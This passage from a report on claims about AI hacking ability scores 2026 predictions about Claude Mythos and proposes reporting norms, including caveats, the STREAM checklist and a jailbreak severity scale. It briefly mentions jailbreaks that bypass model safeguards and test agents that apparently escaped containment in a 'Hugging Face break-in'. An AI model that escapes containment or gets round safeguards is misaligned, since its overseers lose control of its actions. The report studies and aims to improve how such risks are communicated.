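Anthropic reported that its Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Software Improvement Group, a software assessment firm. Anthropic was also scanning open-source projects itself. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidate flaws by 22 May and confirmed 1,726 of them, or 90.8%. If the 1,900 were typical, about 20,900 of the candidates would be real,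 but the number would be lower if the firms started with the most convincing ones.

By 2 October, Anthropic knew of patches for only 516 of the 6,157 flaws it had disclosed to maintainers, which left 5,641 without a known patch. If attackers had a 1% chance of finding and using each of these before it was fixed, they would still exploit about 56.

Attackers now exploit flaws very soon after disclosure. In August, attackers began using a serious GitLab flaw shortly after it became public (Arghire, 2026, *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*). In September, attackers exploited another GitLab flaw one day after disclosure (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*). Neither article shows that the attackers used AI.

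The visible harm in October was smaller than the name "Black October" suggests. Most of the sites that went down over PHP did so by choice, as a precaution, though the downtime was still a real loss. Attackers may also have broken into sites whose owners don't know it yet, so the harm known by December is probably an undercount.

### Scoring the predictions

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) is an unusually honest attempt to check a prediction. Lambert, who writes about open AI models, had argued in April, in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that fears about open-weight models were misguided. A few weeks before the October disclosures he went further, writing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been released as an open-weight model. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and little had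 visibly changed in over a month.

On 30 October he mostly stood by this but was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for a costly, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also quoted the warnings he had objected to, so readers can judge how accurate each side was.

| Who and when | Claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wiblin, April | Mythos in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster" | No disaster so far, with GLM-5.3 the nearest test |
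| Anthropic, April | Such abilities would spread before long, and the fallout "could be severe" | Right about the spread; "could" is nearly impossible to refute |
| Mowshowitz, April | Attackers would have zero-days for nearly all software, causing "chaos" | Partly right, mainly for people who run websites |
| Cheng and colleagues, May | Mythos-level models widely available in 6 to 12 months | Close, and slightly slow for finding flaws |
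| August letter | Far more widespread attacks within months | Right |
| Newport, April | No evidence yet that Mythos changed much | Wrong on exploits within about a month |
| Lambert, early October | An open-weight Mythos would have been "more or less fine" | Too relaxed, as he partly accepts |

The scores are rough, because almost nobody gave a probability or said what would count as a disaster. The October events are also weaker evidence against Lambert than they look, because researchers found the PHP flaws with a closed model and nobody has shown that the attackers used an open one. His narrower claim, that open-weight models would not cause harm of a new kind, is still mostly untested. Companies may also have kept the world "fine" by taking the April warnings seriously.

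Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, also corrected himself, withdrawing his description of Mythos as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He noted that iPhones are very hard to attack and that Anthropic had not shown enough to support the claim. But he still thought the wider alarm was justified. He argued that if other models were as good as Mythos, that was a reason for more concern, a view the October findings support.

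Sceptics' record looks worse when it covers AI in general. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters (people with strong prediction records) and the public missed by the most, and AI experts also expected slower progress than occurred. Todd was more bullish than most, but even he had predicted that models would score only 32% on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

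Todd's review found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, so some skepticism about their claims is reasonable, but not the near-total skepticism Newport proposed. But the forecasts Todd reviewed weren't about hacking, and accurate predictions of benchmark results don't prove that predictions of harm will be as accurate.

### What underreaction costs

The clearest harm is lost patching time. Suppose a company needs six months to list all its software, find out what is exposed to the internet and automate its updates. If it started when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it would finish two weeks before the PHP fixes. If it dismissed the announcement and waited for the August letter, it would finish in late February 2027. Under the decision rule for precautions, this work was worth doing even if the company thought the announcement was probably exaggerated, because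 it also protects against ordinary attackers.

Software makers who dismiss a real result can also lose time. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* studied 18 Firefox security patches and found a median of 19 days between the fix and the release that carried it to users. During that time, anyone reading the public code could work out the flaw from the fix. Most other software takes longer to reach users, since Firefox updates itself. Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly small releases, which suggests that it takes automated exploits seriously.

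Old judgements about which flaws matter can also be too lenient. According to an account that Mowshowitz relays, the PHP bug was 14 years old and someone had noticed it in 2024, but nobody considered it significant. That may have been reasonable at the time, when exploiting it would have taken rare skill. Epoch cites accounts from Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks of Mythos Preview combining minor flaws into serious ones. A company that dismissed those accounts would have less reason to recheck the flaws it had judged minor.

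Hiring takes months, so a company that waits for proof will recruit when everyone else does. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that October's disclosures had strained incident responders. A company that had signed a contract with responders in the spring would have had somebody to call. There are no good figures on how many companies delayed hiring because they thought the threat was hype.

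Governments that wait have fewer choices. Z.ai decided for itself to delay GLM-5.3 by two weeks, and once it published the weights, no later rule could withdraw them. Preparing late can also cause overreaction. If officials had spent April building a test of what a bypass adds, they could have run it before restricting Fable 5 in June.

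## Reporting norms that could calibrate readers

People who inflated AI hacking results and people who dismissed them often repeated a result without stating its conditions, so better reporting might help both groups. Nobody seems to have tested this on hacking claims, but psychologists at Cardiff University have tested it on health news, with modest results.

### Rewording the press release

In their randomised trial, Adams and colleagues asked nine British press offices to send them health press releases just before issuing them, and assigned each of 312 releases to one of four groups. For one group they suggested claims that fitted the evidence, so a release about a correlation would use "may" or "linked to". For another they suggested an explicit statement about cause, for example that an observational study can't show that wine caused the extra cancers. A third group got both suggestions,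 and the control group got a trivial change, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press offices could refuse any suggestion. Two researchers who didn't know the group assignments then coded the 2,257 resulting news stories.

The share of headlines that matched the evidence rose slightly, from 52% to 56%. The rise came from the releases that got both suggestions, where the share reached 62%. Neither suggestion alone had a measurable effect. The main claims in the stories' text barely changed (60% against 62%), and the share of stories with a statement about cause rose from 10% to 15%, which could be due to chance.

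The trial had little room to find a larger effect because the press offices were already writing carefully. In releases about observational studies, 76% of headlines were cautious in the groups that got rewording suggestions, compared with 70% in the others. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time after a cautious release and 23% after a bold one. Even if the release's wording caused that whole difference, a six-point increase in cautious releases would change news headlines by only about two points. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what a large change in wording would do.

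Comparing the stories without regard to random assignment gives weaker evidence about cause but more information about caveats. A caveat about cause appeared in 20% of stories when the press release included one and in fewer than 1% when it didn't. Reporters almost never add such a caveat themselves, and they usually omit it even when the release provides one.

The trial detected no loss of news coverage from more cautious press releases. Releases made the news 55% of the time whether or not they had been reworded, and 53% of the time with suggested caveats, against 56% without. In their earlier study of journal and university releases, Sumner and colleagues found caveats in only about 15%. Releases with a caveat about cause made the news more often than those without (63% against 47%), though press officers may add caveats to the more interesting studies.

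A faithful press release would pass on any exaggeration in the paper itself. Bratton and colleagues estimated that 40% of 168 peer-reviewed papers with correlational evidence made causal claims.

### Caveats and readers' interest

Writers often leave out caveats because they expect readers to lose interest or not understand them. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) tested both assumptions in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*. In the first experiment, 164 people read nine short science stories, some with no caveat, some ending with a general call for more research, and some adding a specific reason for doubt. On a 100-point scale, the general caveat lowered readers' ratings of the researchers' confidence by about 14 points and the specific one by about 19. Ratings of interest changed by less than half a point. In a follow-up with other readers,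 caveats didn't make the stories seem harder to understand.

Interest could have stayed level because the question was too crude to detect a change. Bott and colleagues checked this by mixing appealing topics with dull ones. The topic changed interest by 10 points and the caveat by 0.2. They also asked 29 journalism students in a mock newsroom which of 16 press releases deserved a story. Caveats made no clear difference to the choices. Of the reasons the students gave for releases with a caveat, 17 concerned the caveat or something close to it and 306 concerned other things.

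Readers on social media may be less receptive to expressions of uncertainty. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, analysed more than two million Twitter posts about research findings. A post one standard deviation more uncertain than usual for that user got about 4% fewer retweets. In an experiment, 292 participants were somewhat less willing to share uncertain versions of ten posts than confident versions, and trusted the uncertain ones less.

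The experiment probably overstates how much ordinary caution reduces sharing. Stavrova and colleagues had a chatbot write the two versions. By their measure, the confident ones were about as certain as an average post, while the uncertain ones were about 3.5 standard deviations more hedged. In one example, a supplement "might potentially enhance" protein absorption. Bott and colleagues tested something closer to a firm sentence followed by one precise limit, which is different from hedging every verb. Still, a 4% loss at each round of sharing would leave the cautious version with about two-thirds of the other's reach after ten rounds.

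### Labels

Labelling a press release takes less work than rewriting it. Since June 2018, British press offices have been able to put three voluntary labels at the top of a medical press release. According to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Communicating medical science*, the labels state whether other scientists have reviewed the research, what type of study it was, and whether it involved people, animals or cells. The Academy had recommended the scheme after a survey in which only 37% of the public trusted evidence from medical research, according to Times Higher Education's *Labelling system for press releases aims to reduce exaggeration* (2018).

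The evidence that labels work is thin. Lethbridge's *The labelling system for medical research press releases* reports on a survey of 29 press officers from about 20 of the roughly 40 institutions that used the scheme. Most thought it had made little or no difference. About 17% thought it had or might have changed their language, and 34% thought it had or might have affected how likely they were to include caveats. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and nobody compared the resulting news with news from unlabelled releases. One press officer described a plausible benefit. When a draft headline claimed a cause, they checked the labels and softened the headline if the study was only observational.

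A similar label for AI hacking could state who ran the test, what the target was and whether anyone defended it. For the April test of Mythos Preview, it would read "UK government institute; simulated network; no defenders". About half the press officers had to invent a study type that the medical scheme lacked, and hacking tests vary even more. "Defended" alone has several meanings, so a yes-or-no label could also mislead readers.

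### What to include in an announcement about AI hacking

The most important condition should be part of the claim, since reporters drop most caveats that are stated separately. A reporter can't drop the condition from "AI takes over undefended test network" without rewriting the sentence. AISI's April post included two conditions in its main conclusion but left them out of its closing advice. Repeating "small" and "once inside the network" there would have added five words, and a reporter who quoted only the advice would have reported the claim correctly.

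Reports should give the number of attempts alongside the number of successes. AISI reported 3 successes in 10 attempts, so outsiders could work out how uncertain the result was. Reports should also give the median time as well as the fastest, and for Zero Energy the median would have been no harder to publish. Reports on tools that search for flaws usually omit the false-alarm rate. Publishing that rate for Mythos Preview's raw output on launch day would have answered Schneier and Lie's main complaint.

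Naming the harness would have prevented much of the argument about AISLE's experiment. In the tests that followed, Claude Opus 4.6 always missed the old OpenBSD flaw in one setup and always found it in another, so it would be misleading to say either that it can't find the flaw or that it always does. Adding "when shown the right code" to the title *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* would have made it accurate.

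Comparing the result with a baseline is harder, because someone has to choose the baseline. In the 2024 debate over openly released models, Kapoor and colleagues argued for judging marginal risk, the danger a system adds to what people could already do with existing tools. Applied to reporting, this means that every claimed ability should be compared with the best existing alternative. The British NCSC followed this rule in November, when it noted that attackers were using familiar weaknesses but with greater speed and scale. BeInCrypto broke it by comparing Mythos Preview with a baseline a year out of date.

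Reporting only marginal risk can also hide a growing danger. Suppose attackers can breach 2% of companies with existing tools, and each of five new models raises that by one percentage point. Every announcement could truthfully report a small increase, even though the share of companies at risk rose from 2% to 7%. Announcements should therefore give the total as well as the increase, and measure the increase from the same fixed date.

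Press releases and news stories about health research seldom disclose funding or conflicts of interest. *Disclosure of study funding and author conflicts of interest in press releases* (Sumner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) examined 996 papers from 2011, along with their press releases and the resulting news stories. A funder was named in 94% of the papers, 29% of the releases and 9% of the stories. About a quarter of the papers declared an author's conflict of interest, but fewer than 2% of the releases or stories mentioned one. Stories named the funder 22% of the time when the release did, and 7% when it didn't. Reporters who repeated the 80% ransomware figure would have had a good reason to check it if the first line they read had disclosed that a security vendor paid for the work.

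In reports on AI hacking, disclosing who had access to the model matters as much as disclosing who funded the work. In April, several institutions repeated a warning that came mostly from Anthropic. If they had stated who had used the model, readers would have known these were repeats of one report. Disclosure can also make readers too dismissive. Anthropic, Booz Allen, AISLE and Semgrep all sell something related to their findings, and a reader who ignored every source with a financial interest would ignore most of the people who have run the models.

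Corrections come too late for many readers, and even those who see them may not fully absorb them. Bott and colleagues describe experiments in which people read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire. When asked about the cause, they kept mentioning the cylinders even after learning that the closet was empty. A correction mostly helps people who read the article later, so it has to appear at the top of every copy, with the old claim, the new one and the date. The March 2026 copy of Sivesind's ransomware article had no such note. Reassuring stories need dates too. A line under Martin's "not a threat" headline explaining that it covered only Anthropic's four lattice papers would have stopped readers from applying it to the discoveries that officials announced the next day.

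### STREAM

Evaluators of chemical and biological risk already have a detailed checklist. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts and drew up 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. The criteria fall into six groups:

1. Threat relevance, including which results would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability.
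2. How the test works and who or what grades it.
3. Elicitation, including the exact model version and which safeguards were active.
4. Performance, including the number of runs and the uncertainty.
5. Baselines, such as the scores of human experts.
6. Interpretation, including what would prove the conclusion wrong.

STREAM rates only the reporting, so a high score doesn't mean the test was well designed. A badly designed test could score full marks if its report described it honestly.

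Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to reports on three models from spring 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion at least in part, and for 8 of those, at least one met it in full. Companies could therefore improve a lot by copying each other. No report met the other seven criteria, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation fully and stating what would refute the conclusion. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, though they sent their judgements to the companies for objections.

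Two of their examples show how an omission can make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers later used their recommended and harder version, in which it must pick every correct answer, and o3 beat o1 by 44% to 35%. Someone who saw only the first result would have thought the new model was no better. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the rest. (On one test the experts had taken the harder version, which flatters the model.)

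McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend STREAM to cybersecurity. The extended version would need items on active defenders, starting access and the token budget. STREAM's criterion on what would refute a conclusion may be the most useful to carry over. If an evaluator writes down beforehand that fewer than two successes in ten would count as "not yet capable", neither the evaluator nor a critic can change that threshold after seeing the score.

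### Severity scores

Security staff are used to severity scores because the industry already rates software flaws from 0 to 10. After the US government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic proposed a similar scale for jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. Riegler and colleagues describe an early draft of this Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which Anthropic is developing with its Glasswing partners. Scores run from 0 to 4 and depend on how much ability the jailbreak adds, how many kinds of task it helps with, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily others could discover it.

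The scale measures marginal risk, so a finding scores zero if a public tool gives an equivalent result in a reasonable time, in an equivalent harness and without extra expert help. On the evidence Anthropic published, the bypass that prompted the export controls would probably have scored zero or close to it, since eight other models reproduced the one exploit demonstration. Officials who had that score might still have acted, but they would have had to explain what it missed.

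The conditions attached to the zero matter just as much. AISLE's first experiment gave small models the flawed function and often some hints, which counts as expert help, so under this rule nobody could have used it to show that Mythos Preview added nothing. AISLE's follow-up, in which a scanner searched whole files, would be a much fairer comparison.

A score of zero means a bypass is no worse than what is already public, so a bypass that scores zero isn't necessarily safe. If the public tools are dangerous, it can still help a criminal who has only that model. The scale's drafters also have a stake in low scores. Riegler and colleagues consider it an open question whether the scale will become a shared standard that no single company controls.

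### Words for probability

A directive for American intelligence analysts defines "likely" as a 55–80% chance and "very likely" as 80–95%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, defines "likely" as at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. An 85% chance is therefore "very likely" under the analysts' scale but only "likely" under the panel's. Readers who don't know which scale applies, or that there is a scale, will interpret the words in their own way.

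Reports can help readers by printing a number beside each probability word. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review of how doctors and patients learn about medicines, notes that people interpret probability words more consistently when numbers accompany them. Numbers also seem to do little harm to trust. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*) ran a survey experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. Giving a range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it didn't affect trust in the source.

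*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a 2025 review, reports that a vague admission such as "There is some uncertainty around this estimate" may produce more distrust than a range does, though the effects are small. In the older studies covered by *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

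After Zero Energy, the British NCSC wrote that it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British enterprise networks. A numerical probability would have clarified "likely", but the vagueness of "a proportion" is a bigger problem. A 60% chance that models could breach 1% of networks calls for a different response from a 60% chance that they could breach 40%. Assigning fixed probabilities to words like "likely" is useful only if the event is defined just as precisely.

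### Incident reports

Tests can't show how often AI hacking happens outside the laboratory, and surveys and vendors' counts measure it poorly. Mandatory incident reports could help. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the recent failures during AI companies' tests came from faulty test environments that years-old security standards would have prevented. Thallam suggests that Congress could require companies to report such incidents, whether or not Mythos lived up to its marketing.

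A standard form would have been useful after the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI had needed to list the barriers between its agents and the internet, including which ones worked and which had a known fault, readers could have judged whether the agents escaped through skill or because the company contained them badly. For attacks by criminals, the form should record what evidence there is, if any, that AI took part, such as the AI company's logs or an investigator's guess from the style of the code.

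Incident counts could also lead to exaggeration. If 40 companies report in the first year and 120 in the second, the total may triple even if the number of attacks stays the same. Publishing the number of organisations that were required to report alongside the number of incidents would let readers distinguish an increase in attacks from an increase in reporting.

### Two sentences about one test

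Both sentences below are invented, and both describe the April test in which Mythos Preview attacked The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network.

- Inflated: "Claude Mythos can take over corporate networks by itself."
- Deflated: "Claude Mythos usually fails to take over even an undefended test network."

The inflated sentence generalizes from one simulated network to corporate networks. Changing "can take over corporate networks" to "took over a simulated company network" fixes that, because it describes what happened. The sentence should also include the number of attempts and the fact that the simulated network had no defenders, because without that fact a bank's security chief can't tell whether the result applies to the bank.

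The deflated sentence is true, since seven of ten attempts fell short, and it keeps the most important condition. But it misleads by omitting that no earlier model had finished the attack, which is why the three successes were newsworthy. "Usually fails" is also falsely reassuring, because an attacker can try again.

A calibrated version needs two sentences:

> In a UK government test, Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network with no active defenders in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had managed. It could probably attack small, poorly defended companies once inside their networks, but the test doesn't show how it would do against a security team.

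That is more than 50 words, compared with nine for the inflated sentence, and too long for a headline. The headline "AI takes over undefended test network in 3 of 10 tries, a first" keeps the condition, the number of attempts and the baseline. A briefing for officials has more room, so it should add that the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, that each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and that the model was still making progress when it reached the limit.

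### Why the norms might fail

Companies gain from impressive claims, so they may adopt only the norms that don't hurt their interests. Gupta and Reddie (2026) warn in *The LLM Mirage* that industry-funded safety benchmarks can become "transparency theater", in which large companies grade themselves. They are criticising rules based on computing power, but a checklist that a company fills in about its own model has the same weakness. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that companies write these reports in a hurry to meet commercial schedules.

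In the health evidence, careful press releases got as much coverage as bold ones, which suggests that companies have less incentive to exaggerate than they may assume. But the first company to report carefully could still be shared less online, and may worry that investors will compare its claims with a rival's bolder ones. Reporters and large customers could remove that disadvantage by asking every company for the same few facts. Newsrooms don't need a law to refuse to print a success count without the number of attempts. An independent check on the day of publication also helps, as CIRG's statement on the lattice papers did.

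Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some details. Anthropic, for example, couldn't describe thousands of flaws that had no fix yet. STREAM recommends that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement. Reed and colleagues gave credit for an omitted detail only when the report included such a statement. Much of what readers lacked in April wasn't sensitive. A false-alarm rate or a list of the tools used with the model wouldn't have helped anyone attack a particular program. An outside statement is a weaker safeguard in cases like the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in December, because even the name of the affected system might guide attackers. But a panel could still have said how urgent the problem was without naming the system.

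Readers skip caveats, but the experiments on caveats don't measure how often, because participants had to click through every screen of the story. Real readers often stop at the headline, which is the best argument for building conditions into the claim and keeping caveats few. In another experiment, Bott and colleagues added caveats that made no sense as limitations, such as extra activity in a brain region unrelated to the conclusion. These still lowered the researchers' apparent confidence by about 6 points. Boilerplate warnings can therefore make a strong result look weaker without any explanation, and a commentator who wants to dismiss a finding can use them on purpose.

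The most serious objection is that caveats give people an excuse to do nothing. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports parallel trials in Norway and the United States in which people who read about the uncertainty in a study of wearing glasses against COVID-19 were less likely to plan to wear them. The researchers thought this logical, and it is if the evidence is weak, but readers go wrong when they treat "uncertain" as "no". An announcement can guard against that by stating uncertainty in both directions, as AISI did when it described its Zero Energy findings as a lower bound.

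A report can also point out which actions make sense whatever the answer is. Suppose the evidence puts a company's chance of a breach somewhere between 5% and 30%. The $200,000 monitoring in the earlier example was worth buying if that chance was above 4%, so the company can buy it now without settling the argument. At $400,000 the threshold rises to 8%, which is inside the range, so the company has a reason to find out more before it spends the money. CIRG recommended an action that made sense either way in November, when it judged the lattice attack hopelessly impractical but still told organisations to keep moving to the new standards.
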